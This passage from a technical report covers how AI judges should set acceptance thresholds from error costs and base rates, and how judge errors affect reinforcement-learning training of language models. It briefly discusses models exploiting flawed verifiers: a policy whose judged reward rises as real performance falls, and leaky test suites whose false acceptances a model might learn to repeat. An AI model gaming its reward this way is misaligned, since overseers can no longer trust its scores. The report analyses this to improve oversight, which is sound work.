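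L is the slope of the ROC curve. When the judge loosens its threshold slightly, the slope is the increase in the share of correct answers it accepts divided by the increase in the share of wrong answers it accepts. Loosening reduces the total burden of errors where the slope is steeper than the required likelihood ratio, and tightening reduces it where the slope is shallower, so the best threshold is where the slope equals that ratio. An appendix on medical testing from the US National Academies derives the same condition with calculus, by setting the rate of change of the total burden of both errors to zero.

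The judge in this report's first table provides a check. Its stricter threshold gave up 27% of the correct answers to avoid 20% of the wrong ones, an average slope of 1.33. With a base rate of 60%, the required likelihood ratio is two-thirds of the cost ratio, so it equals 1.33 when the cost ratio is 2. Counting the errors gave the same break-even point.

### A worked example

Under the bell-curve assumption, the threshold has a simple formula. Put the peak for correct answers at +d′/2 and the peak for wrong answers at −d′/2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. At a score of x, the likelihood ratio is then e raised to the power d′x. Setting this equal to the required value and taking logarithms gives the threshold t that Maniscalco and colleagues derive:

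t = ln[((1 − b)/b) × (C_FA/C_FR)] / d′

The judge accepts a share Φ(d′/2 − t) of correct answers and Φ(−d′/2 − t) of wrong ones. (*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two expressions for people who have to say whether they have seen an item before.)

For a judge with a d′ of 1, a base rate of 70% and a cost ratio of 10, the required likelihood ratio is (0.3/0.7) × 10 = 4.29. The threshold is the logarithm of this ratio divided by d′, or 1.46/1 = 1.46. The judge then accepts Φ(−0.96), or 17%, of the correct answers and Φ(−1.96), or 2.5%, of the wrong ones. In units of one false rejection, the expected cost per answer is 0.3 × 0.025 × 10 for false acceptances plus 0.7 × 0.83 for false rejections, or 0.66 in total.

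Setting the cost ratio to 1 gives the threshold that maximises accuracy, which is lower, at −0.85. The table compares the two thresholds for this judge and for one with a d′ of 2, and includes the two policies that need no judge.

| Policy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, lowest cost | 17% | 2.5% | 41% | 0.66 |
| d′ = 1, highest accuracy | 91% | 64% | 75% | 1.97 |
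| d′ = 2, lowest cost | 61% | 4.2% | 71% | 0.40 |
| d′ = 2, highest accuracy | 92% | 28% | 86% | 0.90 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 70% | 3.00 |

The weaker judge's most accurate threshold costs three times as much as its lowest-cost threshold, which is only 41% accurate. Accepting everything unread would be 70% accurate. The better judge is 86% accurate at its most accurate threshold, but using it there still costs more than using the weaker judge at its lowest-cost threshold or rejecting everything without a judge.

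The weaker judge barely earns its place. At its best threshold it saves 0.04 per answer compared with rejecting everything, so if running it costs more than 4% of a false rejection, the developer should not use it. The better judge saves 0.30. How much a judge can save also depends on the cost ratio. With a d′ of 1 and a base rate of 70%, the best threshold saves about 31% of the cost of rejecting everything when the cost ratio is 3, 6% when it is 10, and under 1% when it is 30. (Rejecting everything is the worst case for a developer who has somewhere else to send doubtful answers, and deferral changes the thresholds as well.)

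The formula divides by d′, so low discrimination pushes the best threshold to extremes. With a d′ of 0.5, the threshold in the example rises to 2.9, and the judge should accept only about 0.4% of the correct answers. If the logarithm were negative, as it is when false acceptances do little harm or wrong answers are rare, the same judge should accept nearly everything. A very weak judge is therefore of little use unless accepting everything and rejecting everything have similar costs.

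The 91% requirement applies to the least convincing answer that the judge accepts, which has a one-in-eleven (about 9%) chance of being wrong. The error rate across all accepted answers is lower, at about 6% for the weaker judge in the example. A developer who loosened the threshold until 9% of all accepted answers were wrong would accept some answers that it would be better to reject.

### When the curves have different widths

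The formula for t holds only if the two bell curves have the same width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models, recommends also fitting a version with different widths to see whether a model's evidence varies more for correct answers or for wrong ones.

A difference in spread can decide whether a judge is worth using. If the weaker judge's peaks stay where they were but the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores rises from 1 to 1.5, some wrong answers score extremely well. The likelihood ratio then rises with the score to a maximum of 2.24, below the required 4.29, and falls after that because the very highest scores come increasingly from wrong answers. No answer is ever more than 84% likely to be correct, so at a cost ratio of 10 the developer should reject everything. Someone who assumed equal widths and kept the threshold at 1.46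 would accept almost 10% of the wrong answers, at a cost of 0.87 per answer.

High cost ratios put the threshold far out in the tail of the wrong answers' scores, where an evaluator has the fewest examples and the result depends most on the assumed shape of the distribution. With enough labelled answers, it is safer to calculate the cost at each possible threshold directly from the measured error rates and choose the threshold with the lowest cost. The formula is still useful for seeing how far a change in error costs or base rate should move the threshold.

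### When the base rate changes

Evaluators often test judges on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. A judge's two error rates can stay the same when that mix changes, but the best threshold changes with it. At a cost ratio of 10, the likelihood ratio required to accept an answer is 10 on a test set where half the answers are correct, but 1.1 in use if 90% are correct.

For the judge with a d′ of 1, the threshold tuned on the half-correct set accepts 3.6% of correct answers and 0.25% of wrong ones. When 90% of answers are correct, this threshold has an average cost of 0.87 per answer, compared with 0.58 for the best threshold and 0.90 for rejecting everything. The judge loses almost all its value because it rejects 96% of the correct answers.

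The opposite shift does more damage. Suppose a developer sets the threshold while the model is right 90% of the time, then gives the model harder questions that it gets right half the time. The judge still accepts 27% of wrong answers, and the cost rises to 1.54 per answer, compared with 0.50 for rejecting everything.

The mix of cases in a test set can also mislead a developer who chooses between thresholds by their scores. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) examines an AI model that judges from images whether damaged buildings are unsafe. If many buildings in the test set are unsafe, a model that calls buildings unsafe more readily can gain in both accuracy and macro-F1, even if it has become no better, or even worse, at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

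Elkan gives a way to correct a judge's probabilities when the base rate changes. The correction divides the odds that an answer is correct by the base-rate odds in the calibration set, then multiplies by the base-rate odds in use. If a judge calibrated on a half-correct set gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, the odds are 4 to 1. If 90% of answers in use are correct, the odds become 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, or 97%. At a cost ratio of 10, the acceptance threshold is 91%, so the judge should accept this answer, which it would have rejected at the uncorrected 80%. With this base rate and cost ratio, the judge should accept any answer it originally put at 53% or more.

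The correction assumes that only the proportions of correct and wrong answers have changed, and that each kind still looks the way it did before. This assumption often fails in AI oversight. When a model improves, its base rate rises, but its remaining mistakes may also become harder to spot, as in the study of stronger answering models that Gupta and Joshi cite. Correcting only for the base rate would then loosen the threshold just as the judge was becoming less able to catch errors. A developer who sees the base rate change should measure the error rates again before changing the threshold.

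### When the judge's probabilities are wrong

The rule also fails if the judge's stated probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose an overconfident judge states the square of the true odds, so it reports 9 to 1 when the true odds are 3 to 1. If the developer accepts answers at stated odds of 10 to 1 or higher, the least convincing accepted answer has true odds of only about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance of being correct. In the worked example with a d′ of 1, this judge would accept 58% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. The cost would be 0.93 per answer, again worse than rejecting everything.

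This judge still ranks the answers in the right order, so moving the threshold on its stated probability from 91% to 99% brings the cost back to 0.66. Elkan recommends the same remedy for naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical programs whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1 but whose rankings tend to be sound. The best threshold is the stated probability that corresponds to the true probability the costs require, and the user can find it by experiment.

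This method doesn't require the judge to report probabilities. Many commercial AI models don't give users reliable access to internal scores. For these, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes asking for a graded verdict and applying a threshold to the grade. On a ten-point scale, the developer could measure the share of labelled answers that are correct at each grade, then accept the grades where that share is at least 91%. The labelled answers must have the same base rate of correct answers as those in use, or the developer must reweight them. A coarse scale limits the choice of thresholds. If 85% of answers graded 9 and 97% of those graded 10 are correct, the developer can't set a threshold at exactly 91%, and the judge should accept only answers graded 10.

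### Capping false acceptances instead

These calculations require a numerical cost for each error, and some people doubt that one exists. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is much rarer than the other, observes that assigning such costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of medical screening, where the consequences of an error include anxiety and pain.

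Feng and colleagues describe one workaround, which is to set the cost ratio from the class sizes, giving more weight to errors on the rarer class. If wrong answers are rarer, the cost ratio becomes b/(1 − b) and the required likelihood ratio is always 1, which is also the threshold that maximises Youden's index. A false acceptance then counts as much as 2.3 false rejections when 70% of answers are correct and 9 when 90% are, regardless of how much harm either error does.

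In the Neyman–Pearson approach, the developer sets the highest false acceptance rate they will tolerate and minimises false rejections within that limit, instead of weighting the two kinds of error. The best rule still accepts every answer whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, so the ROC curve is the same and only the method of choosing a point on it changes. With a limit of 5%, a judge with a d′ of 1 accepts 26% of correct answers, and a judge with a d′ of 2 accepts 64%.

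The developer needs only the scores of wrong answers to set this threshold. The cap also still holds when the base rate changes, as long as wrong answers stay as hard to recognise as before, but the number of wrong answers that get through changes. Out of 1,000 answers, a 5% cap lets through 5 wrong ones when 90% of the answers are correct and 40 when 20% are.

If a developer sets the threshold so that exactly 5% of a sample of wrong answers pass, such as 15 of 300, the true rate at which wrong answers pass is more likely than not to exceed 5%. Feng and colleagues describe a method that ranks the sampled scores and picks a stricter threshold, so that the true rate stays under the cap with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence with 300 independent wrong answers, the threshold may let through at most 8 of them, or 2.7%. For a weak judge with a d′ of 1, this stricter threshold lowers the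 share of correct answers accepted from 26% to about 18%. With fewer than 59 wrong answers, no threshold taken from the ranked scores gives 95% confidence.

The problem gets worse if the developer uses the same data to build the judge's score and to set its threshold. Huang simulated screening tests that combined three or six biological markers and had to detect 95% of the cases in the protected class. The tests met this target exactly on the data used to build them but fell short on average on new data. Huang attributes the shortfall to over-optimism, which arises because the fitting procedure selects combinations that happen to perform well in the sample. Setting the threshold on separate answers avoids this bias but requires more labels.

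### Whether a cap avoids setting a price

Choosing one cap on the false acceptance rate over another trades false acceptances against false rejections. This is true even for those who object to putting a number on harm and see the cap as a duty not to trade a security hole or a dangerous instruction against rejected answers. For the judge with a d′ of 1 and 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct, tightening the cap from 5% to 4% prevents three false acceptances and causes about 23 more false rejections. Loosening it to 6% adds three false acceptances and prevents about 21 false rejections. Someone who knows these figures and prefers 5% is treating a false acceptance as worth between 7 and 8 false rejections.

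The implied cost ratio is the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen point, multiplied by b/(1 − b). The slope plays a similar role in Huang's analysis, which approximates the capped problem by a weighted sum of the two success rates, with the slope as the weight. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) puts the connection to practical use by treating problems with caps as problems with costs. For a judge with a d′ of 1, these are the prices that two common caps imply:

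| Base rate | Cost ratio implied by a 5% cap | Cost ratio implied by a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 14 |
| 90% | 28 | 56 |

A developer who applies a 5% cap everywhere therefore treats a false acceptance as 36 times more serious on easy questions than on hard ones. On the hard questions, the cap implies that a false acceptance is less serious than a false rejection, which few people who chose a cap for safety would endorse. A cap of zero implies that a false acceptance is infinitely more serious than a false rejection, and under the bell-curve assumption the developer can meet it only by rejecting everything.

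Statisticians have argued over a version of this reply for decades. Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley held that reasonable users of Neyman and Pearson's theory should act as if they had assigned probabilities and values to the outcomes. Allan Birnbaum accepted this for real decisions but not for judgements about evidence. His counterexample compares two procedures. The first is a test that makes each type of error 5% of the time. The second tosses a coin to choose between two tests, one that makes false acceptances 10% of the time and never makes false rejections, and one that does the reverse. The overall error rates are the same, but the second procedure sometimes gives a certain result, so the two do not provide the same evidence.

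Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, thought that Birnbaum had misunderstood the argument, and that the argument was irrelevant anyway because Savage had already derived the need for probabilities and values from more basic assumptions about consistent choice. Smith's own objection to the theory was that any real decision involves gains and losses. He normally assumed that the bus from his road to London Airport would come on time, because he only rode it to the shops. When he had to get a friend to a plane, he allowed at least an extra hour, although the evidence about the bus was the same. A weak judge's verdict is also a decision whenever it is used to change a model or release an answer, so Birnbaum's exception for evidence does not apply, and the acceptance threshold still implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error.

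In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, Pearson wrote that he and Neyman had deliberately left the choice of significance level, the equivalent of the cap, to personal judgement. *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) suggests that scientists who know neither the base rate nor the costs should test at several levels and report all the results. A developer can likewise show a review board what each cap would accept and reject, but the board still has to pick one cap because each answer must eventually be either released or withheld.

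The objection is right that people may be able to agree on a cap for the false acceptance rate when they cannot agree on how much a false acceptance costs. An outside auditor can also check that rate, but cannot check in the same way whether a stated cost is honest. These are good reasons to publish a cap, as long as the developer also works out the implied cost ratio and asks whether anyone would defend it. Many developers will not have done this. Herzog (2016) writes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to state the trade-off they have adopted between benefits and harms, or are unaware of it.

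An AI judge's threshold also implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose it. The standard formula in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) finds the threshold from measured rates by converting the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted into positions on the bell curve, averaging the two and reversing the sign. Multiplying the result by d′ gives the logarithm of the slope. In the puzzle experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the measured rates of Claude Opus 4.5 imply a cost ratio of about 1.5 when it read the solution alone and about 0.1 after a full debate. The second estimate is rough because it rests on about one false rejection, but it suggests that the debate left the judge with a threshold suited to a task in which rejecting a correct solution is many times worse than accepting a wrong one. A developer with the opposite priorities should raise the threshold before using those verdicts,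 and may then find the debate more useful than its accuracy suggests.

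## Pricing errors in training when the model cannot exploit them

How much an error harms training depends on what causes it. In the simplest case, chance alone decides which correct answers the judge rejects and which wrong answers it accepts. A model cannot learn to trigger such errors, because nothing in an answer makes an error more likely. Few real judges behave this way, but this case can be solved exactly, which makes it easier to work out the harm from more realistic errors.

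### The gap between correct and wrong answers

Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected answer earns 0. A correct answer then earns 1 − FR on average, and a wrong answer earns FA. The difference between them is Youden's index:

(1 − FR) − FA = J

A judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones gives them average rewards of 0.7 and 0.1, a gap of 0.6, compared with a gap of 1 for a perfect judge.

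In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the average reward as J × (true reward) + FA. The FA term is the same for correct and wrong answers, so it cancels when training subtracts the group's average reward. Random errors therefore shrink the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J, and correct answers still receive more on average as long as J is positive.

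J gives the two error rates equal weight at any base rate, but the weight of a single error depends on how many answers are correct. If 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, one percentage point on the false rejection rate is half a correct answer, and one point on the false acceptance rate is 9.5 wrong answers. Weighting these equally, as J does, treats one false rejection as being as harmful as 19 false acceptances.

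The cost ratio is therefore b/(1 − b), the odds that an answer is correct. Weighting errors by class size, the workaround described earlier, usually ignores how much harm the errors do. It does reflect that harm in training with random errors, because correct answers are worth more when they are scarce. In that case, the best threshold maximises J.

### Learning, drift and collapse

In *Rate or Fate?*, the researchers derive how the share of wrong answers changes when GRPO trains a model on random errors. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero. If J is zero, it drifts without any systematic direction. If J is negative, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, its size affects only the speed of learning, so halving J roughly doubles the training needed. (The theory assumes that the model sometimes answers correctly.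 If it never does, there is no correct answer to reinforce.)

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using 10,239 Python programming problems and groups of 8 attempts per problem. They took the true verdicts from a suite of tests and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They trained each version for 1,410 steps, repeated each run five times, and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

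| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted directions. The model improved even when trained with a judge that rejected 70% of correct answers, but it lost nearly all of its ability when trained with a judge only slightly worse than chance.

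The claim that random errors affect only speed has less support. The experiment stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models trained on flipped verdicts were still behind. A developer with a fixed budget would have to release one of those weaker models. The experiment also left out a penalty that many developers add for moving too far from the original model. According to the researchers' analysis, training with that penalty settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point.

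J also fails to predict some results in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which left J at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

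### Why hard and easy questions differ

GRPO also divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, which brings the base rate back into the calculation. For large groups, the equation in *Rate or Fate?* gives the average difference in score between a correct and a wrong answer as:

score gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

Here b is the share of the model's attempts at a single question that are correct, and q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, which equals b × (1 − FR) + (1 − b) × FA. The denominator is largest when the judge accepts half of the answers. Two judges with the same J can therefore produce different score gaps.

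A strict judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same J, 0.6, as a lenient judge that accepts 90% and 30%. The figures below are calculated from the equation, and no experiment has measured them.

| Share of attempts that are wrong | Score gap, strict judge | Score gap, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.78 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 1.28 | 1.78 |

In 1,000 attempts at the hard question, the strict judge accepts 35 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, while the lenient judge accepts 45 correct answers and 285 wrong ones. The extra false acceptances widen the spread of rewards, and dividing by that spread shrinks every score. On the easy question, the strict judge's 285 false rejections have the same effect.

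A percentage point of false acceptance therefore costs more than a point of false rejection on hard questions, and less on easy ones. For individual errors the order is the opposite, because a point of false acceptance on a hard question covers so many wrong answers. The next table gives the cost ratio for a judge that makes each error 20% of the time, with and without the division. (Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, leaves the division out.)

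| Share of attempts that are correct | Cost ratio without the division | Cost ratio with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.7 |

One false rejection does as much harm as about ten false acceptances on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, and the ratio is reversed on a question that it gets right 95% of the time. A developer who uses a single ratio to weight the two errors for all training questions will weight them incorrectly on both hard and easy questions.

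The best threshold varies much less than the cost ratio. To get the likelihood ratio that the judge should require, multiply the last column by the odds that an answer is wrong. The result is about 2 on the hardest questions in the table and 0.5 on the easiest, so the judge should be somewhat stricter than the J-maximising threshold implies on hard questions and somewhat more lenient on easy ones.

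Groups are small in practice, which weakens even this adjustment. On a hard question, a strict judge often rejects every answer in a small group, and the model then learns nothing from that group. With groups of 8, the strict judge's score gap on the hard question is only about 17% larger than the lenient judge's, compared with 40% under the large-group equation. For a judge with a d′ of 1.37 and a question on which 5% of answers are correct, the best threshold gives a score gap only about 3% larger than the threshold that maximises J does. A developer who expects random errors can therefore maximise J, since further tuning would gain little.

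### The experiment with equal J

*Rate or Fate?* compares the two kinds of error directly. At a J of 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when all the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when all were false acceptances. The researchers conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous.

The score-gap equation predicts the same order. At the model's initial solve rate of about 12.8%, the score gap is 1.56 for the judge that makes only false rejections and 0.68 for the judge that makes only false acceptances. With groups of 8, the values are about 0.75 and 0.60. This smaller difference better fits the modest advantage in the results.

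The researchers link the result to the theory's long-run learning rates, but those rates would favour the judge that makes only false acceptances, contrary to the result. The share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the judge never rejects a correct answer, and only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. However, these rates apply when nearly all answers are correct, and even the best model in the experiment solved only about a fifth of the problems.

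The result is therefore good evidence only about hard questions. If the same equation holds for a model that is usually right, false rejections should do more damage at equal J. Testing this would require the same two judges and problems that the model already solves most of the time.

### Correct answers lost to formatting

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that false rejections hold back training. In the audit mentioned earlier, the researchers had a language model answer over 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, then took the 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two other language models re-examined these, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. The researchers then read 200 of the recovered answers and disagreed with the models on one. Most of the checker's errors came from ordinary words in an answer, formatting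 or notation.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not the false rejection rate. There were roughly a million answers in total. If the checker accepted most of the others and they were correct, it rejected around 10% of correct answers. That would be close to the averages reported earlier for rule-based checkers on mathematics.

The false rejection rate was higher during training on difficult problems. The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 hard questions, using a group of 8 answers to each question, and compared the checker's verdicts with those of language-model judges. About 20% of all answers were false rejections. Early in training of one model, the checker found no correct answer in 50% of groups, while the judges found none in 35%. In the 15% of groups where only the checker found none, false rejections removed the entire training signal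 from a question that the model could sometimes answer.

TinyV, the program that gives the paper its name, is a small language model that rechecks answers the checker rejects, which is a form of deferral. Adding it raised scores by up to 10% on a test with hard-to-verify answers, and training also progressed faster. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 54.46 with the false rejections corrected and 51.82 without.

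These results show that repairing false rejections is worthwhile when a checker makes many of them, but not that a false rejection does more harm than a false acceptance. The rule-based checker made few false acceptances to begin with, and the researchers did not repair equal numbers of both errors. The result is also unsurprising because the questions were hard, so few answers were correct and each one the checker rejected took away a large part of what the model could learn.

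### Errors concentrated in one language

A low average false rejection rate can hide a high rate for one group of questions. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave three language models the same 80 mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and sampled 8 answers to each. They compared two checkers, one that requires an exact match with the answer key and a more flexible one that recognises different ways to write the same number.

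The exact checker never accepted a wrong answer, but its false rejection rate varied widely by model and language. For Qwen3-8B, it rejected 64.2% of correct Japanese answers, 12.2% of correct English ones and 7.3% of correct Chinese ones. Qwen3-8B could do the mathematics in Japanese, since 75% of its answers were correct, but in 307 of the 308 false rejections the model had put the number in angle brackets. The other two models had their highest false rejection rates in English, at about 34%, also mostly because of how they formatted the answer.

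With no false acceptances, J is the share of correct answers accepted, which is 0.36 in Japanese, 0.88 in English and 0.93 in Chinese. If the errors were random, the average reward for a correct answer would be less than half as large in Japanese as in English. A developer who looked only at J pooled across languages would miss this difference, and the model would improve more slowly in Japanese.

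However, the errors are systematic because they depend on the brackets. The model sometimes writes Japanese answers without them, so training could in principle teach it to drop the brackets, which would do little harm. In a training test by Zhou and colleagues, true accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the checker's errors still differed greatly between languages. The harm from this kind of error depends on whether the model learns the accepted format quickly, which a developer can check by measuring the false rejection rate for each language during training. Fixing the checker is easier, because a version that ignored formatting would have accepted about 95% of the rejected Japanese answers.

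### How much error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training can work despite many false acceptances and false rejections. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and scored it by the average share of tests its programs passed on 90 held-out problems. With correct rewards, it scored 89.0% late in training. They then reversed all of the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the score was within one percentage point of 89.0%, and with 30% it was about two points lower. At 40% or more it fell sharply.

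The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. For 20% reversal, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it covers only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. The latest version of the paper says that the results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

The way the researchers reversed the rewards also made the errors unusually mild. Reversing every result in a group pushes the model equally hard in the wrong direction. If this happens to 20% of groups, the other 80% still push it in the right direction, so 60% of the original signal remains on average. Reversing the results for 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. The damage differs even though both versions have the same false acceptance rate, false rejection rate and J, perhaps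 because errors on individual answers scramble the order within a group. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Plesner and colleagues also trained the model with 25 combinations of the two error rates. With 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances it reached 0.896, and with the rates swapped it reached 0.878. The design cannot show whether false acceptances are worse. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn every pass into a failure, and another decided whether to turn every failure into a pass. If only one of these happened, all answers that received a test score got the same reward, and the model could learn nothing about correctness from that group. Both errors removed the signal in the same way, so swapping their rates does not change what the model can learn. Plesner and colleagues accordingly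 make explicit that they are not claiming either error is worse in general.

Its experiments with AI judges are closer to real use. A language model predicted whether each program would pass each test, and its predictions became the reward. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the results they should have accepted. The model trained by the 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871, while the one trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined.

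A low false rejection rate was therefore not enough. The smaller judge's acceptances were wrong more often, which suggests that false acceptances harmed training. However, each result comes from a single run, and the researchers measured each judge on answers from the model it was training. The share of acceptances that are wrong also rises when a model gets worse, so it could be a result of poor training as well as a cause. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising as the model's real performance fell, which fits exploitation better than random error.

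### Tests that accept the same wrong program every time

A real test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, so the error does not average out over training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such persistent errors harm a model that learns from them. Zhang trained one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 programming tasks with their original tests, about three per task, and another on the same tasks with about a hundred different tests for each. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time.

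The original tests overstated the model's success in training by 8.37 points, but the version trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Two other small models gave similar results.

The false acceptances were already at their long-run level in the first few training steps, and the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on one mistake that passes the tests. Persistent false acceptances can apparently do little harm if the model has no common trick to learn from them.

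The comparison is between two imperfect test suites. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. Many of the others reflected quirks of the test suites, so the larger suite probably makes false rejections. If its errors also harmed training, the harm from false acceptances could be greater than 0.20 points. The models were small and the training was short, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would find and repeat the errors.

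A developer can find the risky tasks before training. Zhang sampled 16 answers to each task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count closely tracked where false acceptances later earned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. It doesn't measure how much damage those errors will do.

### Judges whose rejections are more reliable

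Some checks, such as incomplete test suites, can prove an answer wrong but cannot prove it correct. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured several such checks on answers by Qwen3-4B before training.

| Check | Accepted answers that are wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, TACO programming problems | 64.5% | 12.1% |
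| Public tests, CodeContests programming problems | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Format and rule checks, ZebraLogic puzzles | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| The model checking its own answers, OlympiadBench mathematics | 46.3% | 87.5% |

The tests and rule checks never reject a correct answer, and when the model rejected its own answers, it was right 95.8% of the time. On TACO, most accepted programs are still wrong because so few programs are correct overall.

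The researchers' training method only makes rejected answers less likely and ignores the content of accepted ones. It scales each adjustment by the share of answers in the group that the judge accepted, so a group with no accepted answers has no effect. Without this scaling, such a group would push the model away from its failures with no indication of which answers are better. The method raised the average chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO.

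This gain may come from avoiding rewards for wrong answers, but it may also come from more varied solutions. GRPO tends to make a model concentrate on one way to solve a problem even when every reward is correct, which lowers the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A comparison on single attempts, or one with perfect rewards, would help separate the two explanations. The results support caution about accepted answers when a check is known to be incomplete, but they don't show how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection.

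### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, they can adjust the rewards instead of the judge. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction reverses the formula for the average reward:

corrected reward = (reward − FA) / J

The strict judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, so an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect judge.

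The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, FR. It multiplies the adjustment for an accepted answer by FR and the adjustment for a rejected answer by FR − 1. For the strict judge, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7, so correct answers receive an average weight of 0 and wrong answers receive −0.6. The gap is still J. Because the correction does not divide by J, it avoids very large rewards when the judge is poor.

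To estimate the false rejection rate during training, the researchers send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV and scale up the number it accepts. They treat every answer that the original checker accepted as correct. That assumption is reasonable for a rule-based checker, but it would mislead a developer whose judge makes many false acceptances. Applied to the first table of this report, the method would give a false rejection rate of 120 out of 720, or 17%, when the true rate is 20%.

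Both corrections have a limited role when errors are random, because the uncorrected rewards already train the model in the right direction on average. The forward correction amounts to subtracting 0.7 from every reward, and the backward correction subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.6. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change the average direction of training, because a model cannot make all of its answers more likely at once. Dividing by a positive number changes only the size of the adjustment.

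Cai and colleagues nevertheless report that both corrections improved training on mathematics and brought results close to those with correct rewards. When training also penalises movement away from the original model, errors that shrink the reward make the penalty relatively stronger. The corrections may have helped partly by restoring the reward's size.

A backward correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In the earlier example with 4 accepted answers out of 16, the scores are the same whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.5 and −0.17. The researchers avoid the cancellation by inserting the corrected values after the normalization. This also changes how GRPO weights its groups, which may explain another part of the improvement.

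Corrections also cannot recover information that the judge did not provide. A judge that accepts 45% of wrong answers and rejects 45% of correct ones has a J of 0.1, and the backward correction gives its accepted answers a reward of 5.5 and its rejected answers −4.5. These rewards still average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, but each one is off by 4.5 or 5.5, so training needs far more samples to average out the noise. Sending rejected answers to a better judge, as TinyV does, adds information and raises J.

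A single correction also fails when error rates differ between questions. With the exact-match checker, the gap between correct and wrong answers for Qwen3-8B is 0.36 in Japanese and 0.88 in English. Dividing both by the same pooled J leaves Japanese with the same disadvantage. The developer would need a separate correction for each language, and the Japanese rewards would still be noisier.

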